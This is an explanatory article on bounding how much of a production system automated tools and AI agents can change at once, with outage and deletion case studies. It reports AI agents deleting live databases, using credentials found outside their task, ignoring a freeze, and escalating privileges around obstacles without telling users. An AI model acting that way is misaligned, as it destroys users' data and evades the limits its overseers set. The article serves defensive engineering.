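# Blast-radius limits for automated agents: bounding how much of a production system an AI can change at once

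## What a blast-radius limit is and why automated action needs one

A blast-radius limit is an enforced bound on how much of a computer system a person, script or AI agent can affect, regardless of intent. The blast radius is everything an action can damage or interrupt if the action is wrong. The term is also used outside AI, in chaos engineering, where engineers break parts of a live system on purpose to learn how it copes. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* recommends keeping any harm to customers small and limited to a few of them.

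Suppose a company runs its website on 400 identical servers, and an engineer asks an AI agent to restart server 217, which has stopped responding. The agent writes a restart command with a selector, which specifies the servers the command applies to. Instead of the name of server 217, the agent enters the label "web", which all 400 servers carry. Without a limit, all 400 servers restart at once and the website goes down. With a cap of five, the same mistake doesn't take down the website, because the software that carries out the command either refuses it or restarts the servers five at a time while the others keep the website running.

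### The parts of a large system

Engineers call each of those servers a node, meaning one physical or virtual machine in a larger pool. Nodes that only run the website's code are interchangeable, so losing one hardly matters. Nodes that store data need more care. When a customer database outgrows a single machine, engineers split it into partitions, or shards, and keep several copies of each shard, called replicas, on different nodes. If one node fails, some customers' records lose one copy, but the other copies remain available. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and computer operations, moving traffic away from front-end machines that hold no data is generally low-risk, but replaying logs or changing which replica leads can disrupt the order or survival of the data.

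Some companies run several complete copies of a service, called cells. Each cell serves only some of the users and can fail without taking down the others. The control plane is the software that configures and schedules the cells, as opposed to the software that answers customers' requests. A well-known example is the control plane of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across a pool of machines. A single request to a control plane can reach every machine it manages, so a one-line command can restart 400 servers.

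An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how it works in a loop. Once given a goal, the agent reasons about the situation, picks a tool and its arguments, and looks at the result, repeating these steps until it decides that it has met the goal.

### At once, per hour, in total

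A blast-radius limit can bound any of three quantities. A concurrency cap bounds how many nodes or shards may be under change or unavailable at once. A rate limit bounds how many actions may start in a given time. A cumulative budget bounds how much an actor may affect in total before it must stop for a check. The table applies each limit alone to the 400 servers, assuming that one restart or erasure takes three minutes.

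| Limit | The command restarts servers | The command erases servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 400 down together for three minutes | All 400 gone in three minutes |
| Concurrency cap of 5 | Never more than 5 down; all 400 done after four hours | Never more than 5 in progress; all 400 gone after four hours |
| Rate limit of 20 an hour | Up to 20 down together; all 400 done in the twentieth hour | All 400 gone in the twentieth hour |
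| Cumulative budget of 10 | 10 restarted, perhaps all together, then a stop | 10 gone, then a stop |

For restarts, a concurrency cap provides nearly all the protection needed. Each server comes back, so it hardly matters that the agent eventually restarts all 400. The same cap protects much less against erasure, which is permanent. An agent limited to five servers at a time can wipe five, move on to the next five, and erase all 400 in 80 rounds without ever exceeding the cap. A stricter cap that also counts unhealthy servers would stop the agent after the first five, but only if the health check detects the loss, and a freshly wiped server may well start up and answer normally.

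The rate limit gives people time to stop the automation. The company's loss is roughly the rate multiplied by the time they take to stop it, so a limit of 20 an hour helps a lot on a weekday morning but less over a weekend, when people may take longer to respond. Only the cumulative budget limits the total. But that budget alone would let the agent take down ten servers at once, which is negligible in a pool of 400 but causes an outage in a pool of twelve.

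### Permissions, approval and rollback do a different job

Permissions determine what an actor may touch. The agent in the example needs permission to restart any of the 400 servers because any of them may fail next, so its mistaken command breaks no rule. Ordinary permissions also specify kinds of action without limiting quantities. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, whose role-based permissions cannot let an agent change the number of running copies of a program while forbidding it to set that number to zero. The operator has to add a separate check that reads the contents of each request.

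Human approval does not by itself limit how much an agent changes. An engineer who sees "restart the faulty web server" will agree to it, and may not check the selector that determines which servers restart. Splitting the job into 400 requests to restart one server each doesn't help much, because each request looks harmless on its own. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists blast-radius control separately from approval gates because an agent behind such gates can still take actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". The two controls still work well together. Google's guidance on resilient systems suggests giving automation a "change budget" that does not refill by itself. Small changes go through without review until they use up the budget, and then a person must raise it or decide on something else.

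Rollback means undoing an action afterwards. It cannot reverse an outage that has already happened, or bring back data if no copy survives. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that an agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, and that the backups were on the same storage volume. Rolling back can also do harm. Joyner, McCune and colleagues point out in *Design for Recovery* that an older version of a program may reopen a security hole that the newer version had closed.

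*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, lists these controls as separate requirements for agents that act on live systems. It calls for narrow permissions, rate limits, circuit breakers (rules that halt automation when something seems to be going wrong) and dry runs, which report what a command would change without changing anything. At the lower levels of autonomy, it also calls for human approval. A dry run would have shown the number 400 in the example, but a person or a rule would still have had to reject it.

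### Why automation needs a bound

A person restarting servers by hand from the wrong list will probably notice the mistake at the first or second machine, but a program can restart every server on that list before anyone has read an alert. In a history of its own automation, Google calls automation "a force multiplier, not a panacea" and notes that multiplying a force does not make it more accurate. Google's early tools combined a file describing what each machine did with a way to log in to many machines in parallel, so engineers could reboot all the search machines at once, which was convenient as long as the file was right. Google's automation later erased a whole storage cluster because of one false assumption about an unused disk, and the data survived only because there were replicas elsewhere.

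Large operators can't leave all the dangerous work to people, because manual work can be too slow. Handing over Google's advertising database from its main copy to a standby once took 30 to 90 minutes of manual work. The automated version took under 30 seconds 95 per cent of the time, and the team calculated that it could not meet its reliability target any other way. A blast-radius limit is a compromise that lets automation carry out the routine handover of one database at full speed and holds up only actions that affect many.

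Another reason to limit automated action is that redundancy relies on machines mostly failing one or a few at a time. Suppose each shard has three replicas, placed at random on three of the 400 nodes. If five nodes fail together, the chance that a given shard has lost all three copies is (5 × 4 × 3) / (400 × 399 × 398), or about one in a million. If 200 nodes fail together, it is about one in eight. Forty times as many failed nodes make the loss more than 100,000 times as likely. An unbounded command can raise the number of failed nodes from five to 200 in seconds, which ordinary hardware faults almost never do.

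Spare capacity runs out just as abruptly. If 400 servers run at 70 per cent of capacity, the load needs 280 of them, so the service can lose 120. Losing one more overloads the rest. According to Google's guidance on resilience, a server that crashes under overload removes all of its capacity, its load shifts to other servers, and the failure can spread, so a fault that began in about a third of the pool may bring down all of it.

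Limits also work without a diagnosis of what went wrong. Joyner and colleagues note that automation without a safety check can make changes so sudden and drastic that they resemble an attack. A cap of five gives the same protection against a mistyped selector, a software bug and an intruder with a stolen password. Google compares the idea to a ship's watertight compartments, which contain flooding whatever caused the hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply it to tools, arguing that no tool should be able to take down production by itself, whether a person or an agent is calling it.

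A cap also delays the right action when that action is large. An urgent security patch for all 400 servers is subject to the same limit as the mistaken restart. Joyner and colleagues recommend building the update machinery to run as fast as anyone might ever need and setting the permitted rate separately, so that operators can raise the rate in an emergency without rebuilding anything. The number of machines affected is also a crude measure of harm, because a cap of five servers still allows the loss of the five that hold the payment records.

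### What language-model agents add

Everything so far applies even to a ten-line script, but people can read a script before it runs. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) contrasts agents with playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that engineers have reviewed, tested and approved. It proposes that an agent hand its changes over to a playbook instead of making them itself. An agent working without a playbook chooses its tools and their settings as it goes, and no reviewer can check in advance everything that affects its behaviour. Podala Narasimha writes that this behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and every piece of content the agent reads during the task, which can include a log line planted by an attacker.

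The same request can also produce different commands on different days. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested early agents on simple virtual machine jobs, repeating the setup jobs eight times with varied wording. The agents were fairly reliable on small jobs and made more errors on jobs with several steps. They ran on GPT-4-generation models, so the success rates are out of date, but researchers testing much newer models in 2026 still repeat each run to average out the variation. Although an operator cannot list every dangerous command beforehand, they can count what any given command would affect.

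Agents also misread their surroundings. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents in simulated software environments, found that models consistently fail to check the current state, such as what a shopping cart already contains, before acting. In operations, an agent can similarly mistake a live system for a spare one. Fortune (2026) reported a case in which this happened to an engineer's agent when the engineer's new laptop was set up slightly wrong.

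Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents overstep on harmless requests. In one task, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that holds two junk files, some project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents they compared deleted the passwords. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0.0 per cent of runs when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, and in 17.1 per cent when the prompt didn't. Users rarely spell this out. Product design also made a large difference. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for the three more permissive products. The researchers built traps into every task, so these figures don't measure how often an agent will overstep in an ordinary week.

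When an agent meets an error, it may look for a way round it, whereas a script usually stops. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) put agents through 2,000 runs in which they met an everyday obstacle, such as a missing file or a refused permission, with no attacker involved. In 64.9 per cent of the runs the agent did something unsafe to get round the obstacle, and in half of those cases it did not tell the user. In one scenario the agent lacked permission to read a file it was supposed to summarise, on a machine that would grant administrator rights without a password. The agent system Magentic-One raised its own privileges in 14 of 18 runs, compared with one in 18 for two other systems running the same model. Telling the models to think longer did not help. The tasks were mostly small desktop and web errands, and "unsafe" includes a good deal of mere snooping, so the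 64.9 per cent figure overstates the danger to a server pool. Still, the PocketOS deletion also began with an ordinary obstacle, a credential mismatch.

Not all agents keep trying after an error. In *ComplexMCP*, OpenAI's GPT-5 did poorly partly because it gave up after temporary errors that a retry would have solved. But an agent that does keep trying is hard to contain with any limit that applies to one action at a time, because each attempt may be small and allowed even when their combined effect is neither. This is a reason to set a cumulative budget.

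Better models may not solve this problem soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates remain low. Even a low rate adds up at the pace agents work. An agent that oversteps once in 1,000 tasks and completes 500 tasks a day will overstep about every other day, and without a limit, nothing bounds the damage if one of those errors involves the wrong selector.

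## Outages and deletions where nothing bounded the action

### Google's Diskerase accident

Google once wiped servers worldwide because its automation used an empty filter. Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter on how the company handles outages, traces the accident to a routine test of the automation that retires old machines. Engineers submitted two requests to shut down the same small installation of servers, which was due for removal. The first request failed. On the second, the automation looked up which machines were in the rack and got an empty result. It used that result to filter the machine database, which treated an empty filter as matching everything. Every machine in every installation of that kind then went into Diskerase, a queue for wiping hard drives.

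In *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Perot and Schulman (2018) give an account from inside Google of what seems to be the same accident, which they describe as the time "we erased our entire Content Delivery Network" (a set of servers placed close to users to answer their requests faster). In their slightly different version, an engineer was trying to send one rack to Diskerase by hand.

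The first alert reported that one small installation had gone offline, so the on-call engineers followed normal procedure and sent its traffic elsewhere. When alerts then arrived from installations around the world, the engineers switched off all of their team's automation. Google does not say exactly when the automation stopped, but it wiped a large number of installations in less than an hour. The shutdown spared some machines that Diskerase had not yet reached when the rebuilding began, and slower erasure would have spared more.

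Users saw little disruption. Within an hour the engineers had moved all the traffic to Google's large installations, which had enough spare capacity for the full load. Those installations had been unaffected only because Google managed their servers differently.

Rebuilding took far longer than wiping. The first installation came back within three hours and most of the capacity within three days, but the rest took another month or two. Google's reinstallation system could not set up thousands of machines at once. A bug limited each of its worker machines to two setup jobs at a time. The system also sent files at the lowest network priority, so transfers failed and some machines rebooted in a loop. The number of machines a company can rebuild in a day is a sensible limit on how many its automation may erase in a day.

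Google blames the accident on missing sanity checks in the automation. Perot and Schulman argue for a broader remedy, because they had seen a second accident with a different cause. After its underlying data changed, a script for retiring old network switches began to match every load balancer of a certain type. Load balancers spread incoming traffic across servers, and these kept working only because the change in their status had not reached them. Fixing each script separately would not have prevented the next such bug, so Google's automation must now get approval from a central service before it disrupts a machine. One of their example rules lets automation retire at most 1 per cent of those load balancers per hour in each data centre.

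### The Amazon S3 outage of 28 February 2017

S3 is the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and many websites and other AWS services depend on it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, the S3 team was looking into a slow billing system that morning. At 9:37 an engineer ran a command meant to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used, but mistyped one of the inputs, and the command removed a larger set.

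Some of those servers supported two other subsystems. One held the index, which records where every stored object in the region is, and the other allocated space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve any requests in the meantime. AWS routinely removed servers and had built these subsystems to lose "significant capacity" with little effect on customers, but this removal exceeded what they could tolerate.

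The engineer had permission to run the command and was following an established playbook. Neither prevented the error, because the playbook left the engineer to type in a value, and that value was wrong. An AI agent that makes changes through a playbook can make the same mistake by entering the wrong target or number.

AWS does not mention any attempt to stop the command, and stopping it would probably not have helped once the two subsystems had gone down. AWS spent the rest of the outage restarting them and checking the index. This took longer than the team expected because S3 had grown enormously in the many years since AWS had last fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions. The index began answering requests again at 12:26, and S3 was back to normal at 13:54, four hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page because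 the page's administration console depended on S3.

AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. This availability floor is the more dependable change because it stops a mistake even if nobody notices that the input was wrong, while slower removal only gives people more time to notice. AWS also checked its other tools for similar gaps and brought forward work on splitting the index into cells.

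### The Google Cloud outage of 2 June 2019

In the third outage, maintenance meant for one location disabled the network in several. Google divides the machines at each site into clusters, each with its own management software, so that a failure of that software in one cluster does little harm. For the same reason, it runs its network control plane, which directs traffic between sites, on several of these clusters. The company's maintenance automation defeated this safeguard (Google Cloud, 2019).

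At 11:45 Pacific time the automation started a maintenance event at a single site and listed the jobs to stop there. The list included clusters that ran the network control plane, and those clusters also contained network control jobs at other sites. A bug let the automation stop several independent clusters at once, even across sites, which it should not have been able to do. Two normally harmless settings also contributed. One made the clusters eligible for this rare kind of maintenance, and the other made the network control jobs stop during maintenance, whereas many other jobs would have moved to another machine.

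Google had designed the network to run for a while without its control plane, and it did so for a few minutes before the routes between the affected sites disappeared. Virtual machines in four regions became unreachable, and in the worst-hit region an average of 96.2 per cent of storage requests failed.

Engineers received alerts within two minutes but did not find the cause and halt the automation until 13:01, 76 minutes after the incident began. Their diagnostic tools were competing for bandwidth on the same congested network, and the backup plan involved engineers travelling to secure facilities. Halting the automation did not restore the network, because the control plane had lost its configuration data at several sites. Engineers had to rebuild and redistribute that data, and full service returned at 16:10, four hours and 25 minutes after the incident began.

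Almost all the harm came in the first few minutes, so a faster halt would have helped only if it had been nearly immediate. A rate limit could have worked if it had forced a long wait between the first site and the second, because engineers would then have had a working network while they diagnosed the problem and might not have needed 76 minutes. Google chose a concurrency cap. It kept the maintenance automation switched off until the automation had safeguards against stopping jobs at several sites at once, and it promised to make the cluster management software reject such requests "regardless of origin". The second safeguard applies whether the request comes from a bug in the maintenance automation or from another program.

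Google was luckier with another fault, which it describes in the same chapter as Diskerase. An engineer sent a configuration change to the whole fleet on a Friday, and nearly every server began to crash and restart in a loop. The affected system happened to limit how quickly it sent full updates to newly started programs, and Google thinks this may have prevented a complete outage. The engineer also happened to be watching the chat channels where colleagues were complaining, and reversed the change within five minutes of sending it.

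### PocketOS: one deletion took the database and its backups

Most well-known agent failures have involved much smaller systems. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, which fits the founder's account.

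*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes an agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with the volume's identifier, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

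Smith (2026), in the second-hand account *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls the credential an AWS key. But Crane describes it as a Railway API token, a stored password that programs use to send commands to Railway, and so does Abdelwahab in Railway's public statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete databases.

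Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token covered everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that the easiest way to set up Railway produced a token with more access than the work needed.

They also describe the backups differently. According to Crane, the backups were deleted with the volume that held them, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane said Railway had recovered the data. The deletion therefore disrupted PocketOS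 for about three days, and early reports of permanent loss were wrong.

The PocketOS agent deleted one volume with one request, so a concurrency cap of one, a rate limit of one deletion an hour and a cumulative budget of one deletion would all have allowed it. A useful limit would have had to account for what the volume contained, or require a person to approve any deletion of a production volume. Google's engineers ran into the same problem in a test when they blocked access to one database out of a hundred. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems, because far more software depended on that database than anyone had realised.

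In response to the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to its API and to backups. Its website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the API, which agents use, deleted immediately. This difference had already affected at least one customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

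The delay protects against deletion of the volume, but an agent can still empty a database with an ordinary database command. When another customer lost data that way and asked for the same recovery, someone replied on the forum that the two were "very different scenarios".

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, including one against running destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the deletion shows that the rules did not limit what the agent could do. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and argues that the systems that receive an agent's requests must enforce the limits.

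### Replit: a freeze that the database did not enforce

An instruction also failed to stop the agent in the Replit case of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose product writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The newsletter AI Eng Simplified adds that the agent described itself as panicking when its queries returned nothing.

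Most of what is public about the case comes from Lemkin's own posts, but the database evidently accepted a destructive command from the agent during the freeze. An enforced freeze is a cumulative budget of zero, meaning that the database, or something in front of it, rejects every change until a person lifts the freeze. A somewhat looser budget could also have worked if it counted records, since an agent allowed to delete 50 records could do minor tidying but could not have removed thousands.

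### Kiro: a disputed outage at AWS

According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an agent had caused an outage at AWS, citing four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

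Amazon disputes much of this. In its published reply, it attributes a "brief" interruption to user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon also said the region was in mainland China and the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

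The press reports also mention a second incident. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* later reported a narrower position, that Amazon denied the second incident had affected a customer-facing AWS service.

In its reply, Amazon denies that AI was the cause but does not directly deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The dispute matters less for setting limits, because on both accounts a person or tool with too much access made too large a change. Amazon responded by requiring a second engineer to review access to production, which is an approval step rather than a blast-radius limit. The separation between AWS's regions and services kept the incident small.

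### Later cases in 2026

In March, according to AI Eng Simplified, an agent running on Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while clearing up duplicates it had created by mistake. In July, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made an error much like the one at PocketOS. It mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups saved only part of the data. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), a security vendor's page, seems to describe the same case and reports that the agent emptied every table in ten minutes.

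In September, a developer asked an agent to repair some software for analysing stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the test folder contained junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the developer's live files and deleted about 48,000. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the deletion took 103 seconds, which is roughly 470 files a second. No person could have reacted in time to save much, but a cumulative budget of 500 deleted files would have stopped the agent after about one second.

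In October, Tom's Hardware relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had erased a finished season of a television competition from a production server (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

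Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells security products, and a count doesn't give an accident rate without the number of agents in use. The public cases also lean towards the dramatic, because deleting a test folder that someone restores in five minutes doesn't make the news. Large companies also have good reason to keep quiet about worse losses.

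### Which limit would have contained each case

The verdicts in the table apply to limits that work as intended and that the software receiving the commands enforces. They are inferences from the published accounts and are less certain for the agent cases, where the exact commands are often unknown.

| Case | What would have contained it | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Diskerase | A cumulative budget on erased machines; a rate limit slow enough for engineers to step in | A concurrency cap that counts only erasures in progress |
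| Amazon S3, 2017 | An availability floor for each subsystem | A slower tool, if nobody noticed the error |
| Google Cloud, 2019 | A concurrency cap of one site, counting every site where the jobs ran | A cap on maintenance events, since there was only one |
| Replit, July 2025 | A freeze enforced by the database; a small budget counted in records | A freeze that the agent could ignore |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | A ban on deleting live environments without approval; the separation between regions did limit the spread | A cap of one environment |
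| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that could not delete volumes; a delay before deletion, covering the backups too | Any cap, rate limit or budget that allowed one volume |
| Live database taken for a test one, July 2026 | A small budget counted in records | A budget counted in databases |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | A cumulative budget of a few hundred files | An alert to a person, with 103 seconds to react |
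| Swedish television season, October 2026 | A delay before deletion; a working backup elsewhere | A budget counted in files, if the season was only a few large ones |

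## Measuring how much an action would affect

A budget of 50 deleted records only works if software can determine, before a command runs, how many records it would delete. Commands usually contain a selector, a folder name or a single identifier rather than a count, so the software has to work out what the command covers, what else would fail as a result, and whether those answers will still be true when the change starts.

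### Turning a selector into a list

The check first runs the selector as a search and lists every matching object by name. If the label "web" matches 400 servers, a cap of five can then reject the command. The search is needed because commands that look alike can affect very different numbers of objects. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*, a manual page for the system's command-line tool, a user can delete objects by name, by label or with the option "--all".

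An empty selector is the most dangerous case, as Google's Diskerase accident showed, and its meaning varies. In Kubernetes' *LabelSelector*, an empty selector matches every object, while a null selector (no selector at all) matches none. The meaning can also change between versions. In a Kubernetes rule that protects running pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs), an empty selector used to cover no pods but now covers all the pods in the rule's section of the cluster, according to the *Deprecated API Migration Guide*. An agent that learned from old examples could easily assume the old meaning.

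A program can ask Kubernetes for one slice of a large set of objects, but a server that doesn't support this filter ignores it and returns the whole set. The only sign is a missing field in the reply (Kubernetes documents this behaviour). A check on how many objects an action would affect should therefore count the objects returned instead of relying on the filter.

AWS Fault Injection Service, a tool for breaking systems on purpose, has safer defaults. An experiment fails if its selector finds no targets, and an empty tag value matches only resources whose tag value is also empty. A limit for agents could go further by rejecting every empty selector and requiring a separate, explicit request to act on everything.

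Where the count happens also matters. Most change requests in Kubernetes apply to a single object, so when the command-line tool acts on a set, it sends a series of requests. If a command changes 400 objects, a check that looks at each request separately will count only one object each time. To get the right total, the software has to count the objects before the tool splits the command, or keep a running total across requests.

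Even a complete list of targets can contain the wrong ones. In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, set out to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites. One team gave another the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app. The deletion API accepted both and deleted whatever the identifier pointed to. In 23 minutes, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get them back (Atlassian, 2022).

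Atlassian's precautions did not catch the error. Its reviewers checked which API the script called, but not the identifiers. A test in the staging environment could not have found the error, because those identifiers did not exist there. The script then ran successfully on 30 live sites, but the list for that run predated the mix-up and held the correct identifiers, so the run did not test the next list. A count alone would not have revealed the error either, because 883 was the expected number. A useful check would have reported the kind of object as well as the count, for example "883 entire customer sites".

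### What a dry run can show

Kubernetes has two kinds of dry run. The client version prints the request without sending it, so it cannot show how the server would respond. The server version puts the request through all the normal checks but stops before saving the result. Kubernetes guarantees that this has no side effects, and the server rejects the dry run if any of the checks would cause them.

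A dry run needs the same permission as the real action, so an agent that can preview a deletion on its own can also carry it out. Operators who want an agent only to preview changes need another program to hold the permission, do the dry run and return the result.

Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from written descriptions, counts the changes in a plan, and a limit can use that count directly. An example plan from its maker, HashiCorp, ends with "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". A rule could reject any plan that destroys something. A rule that allowed one destruction would be much weaker, because Terraform counts a production database and an unused test server as one resource each.

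A preview can't always predict what a step will change. AWS's *AutomationExecutionPreview* sorts the steps of an automated procedure into those that change something, those that only read, and those whose effect is undetermined. A step is undetermined when it hands work to another service or an outside company's API, because the preview cannot determine what happens there. A limit that counts such steps as having no effect could miss large changes, so it is safer to send them to a person.

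### Adding what depends on the targets

A dry run of a restart lists the server that would restart, but not the services that would stop working without it. The count of affected resources has to include those services and anything the system deletes automatically. In Kubernetes, deleting the controller that keeps 50 copies of a program running also deletes the 50 copies, unless the user asks otherwise. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in September had a similar problem, because the junctions in one test folder led to all the other files.

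Large applications often consist of hundreds of small programs, called microservices, that call one another. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) used call records from the Chinese company Alibaba to measure how far the effects of a restart spread. Restarting one service affected a median of eight services. One restart in a hundred affected at least 59, and the widest affected 177. The most connected service had 74 others calling it.

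Software can keep the map of dependencies current as the application changes by rebuilding it from recent call records. Bindschaedler's method took 21 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of cases on the Alibaba data. On a ten-service test application, it found 94 per cent of the true dependencies and produced no false ones. But its accuracy depends on the records, and many companies keep only a sample. When the records covered half of the requests, only 46 per cent of the connections were visible. Missing connections make an action's effects look smaller than they are, so a limit may allow an action it should block.

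Bindschaedler compensates with fixed precautions. The system restarts at most 30 services as a group, and it moves traffic away from any service with more than 20 callers before restarting it. Raising or lowering these thresholds by half did not change how often agents did harm in the experiments, and Bindschaedler credits the short list of permitted actions instead. The live tests are weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. They used applications with ten and eight services, which were too small to reach even the halved thresholds of 15 services and ten callers.

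### Holding the action to the list

A list of targets can go out of date between the check and the action. If the software reruns the selector just before acting, it may find servers that nobody counted. Microsoft's *Target selection in Azure Chaos Studio* says that users can choose targets for deliberate failures by fixing the list in advance or by storing a query that runs when the experiment starts. The query also picks up matching resources added since the preview, so the preview may not match what the experiment affects.

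AWS's tool searches for targets once, at the start of an experiment, and keeps them until the end, so the list can't grow during the run. But a preview made earlier is only approximate, because resources can change after it and the tool may choose among them at random (AWS, 2024). For a limit to hold, the software has to act on the list that passed the check, without searching again.

A matching name doesn't guarantee that an agent is deleting the object it checked, because a new object can take the name of an old one. Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions* lets a program attach an object's unique identifier and version number to a deletion. If either no longer matches, the server rejects the deletion with a conflict error. The ordinary delete command doesn't check the version, so an agent that uses it doesn't get this protection by default.

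Terraform checks a saved plan as a whole before carrying it out. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure and gives each new version of that record a higher serial number. A saved plan includes the serial number it started from, and Terraform refuses to carry out the plan if the latest number is different. The check covers only Terraform's own record, so it won't detect a change that someone has just made by hand in the cloud provider's console.

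### Choosing what to count

Counting nodes is easy and works well when they are interchangeable, but otherwise one node can matter more than a hundred. The company in the earlier example has 400 web servers and needs 280 of them to carry the website's load. Suppose it also has a login database on a single node, which handles 5 per cent of all requests.

| Unit | Restart 100 web servers at once | Restart the login database |
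|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 100 | 1 |
| Share of all 401 nodes | 25% | 0.2% |
| Share of its own pool | 25% | 100% |
| Capacity | 300 servers left, 280 needed | None left |
| Shards unavailable | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic that fails | Almost none | 5% |
| Customers affected | Almost none | Everyone who needs to log in |

A cap of five nodes would block the harmless action and allow the harmful one. A cap of 30 per cent of any pool would block only the harmful one, but percentages are hard to apply to small pools because of rounding. AWS's tool rounds 50 per cent of five machines down to two, and it cannot select 5 per cent of four machines. Counting shards is useful for stored data but not for the web servers, which hold none.

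Traffic is closer to what users notice, but the 5 per cent in the table understates the harm, because a customer who can't log in can't do anything else. Measuring traffic also misses damage that nobody notices yet, such as deleting a backup, which doesn't interrupt any traffic.

The number of customers affected is the closest measure of the real harm, but it is also the hardest to determine. Atlassian first estimated that its deletions had affected about 400 customers, and later put the number at 775. That was less than 0.4 per cent of its customers, so a limit of 1 per cent would have allowed all the deletions.

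The AWS outage in October 2025 is an extreme example of one object outweighing many. AWS explains that a timing bug in its automation left a single address record empty. Programs used that record to find DynamoDB, a database service, in one of AWS's largest regions. A count of changed records would have been one, but InfoQ (2025) reported that customers also had trouble starting new virtual machines and running code on AWS's Lambda service, because both relied on DynamoDB.

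### GuardedAct, a score weighted by traffic

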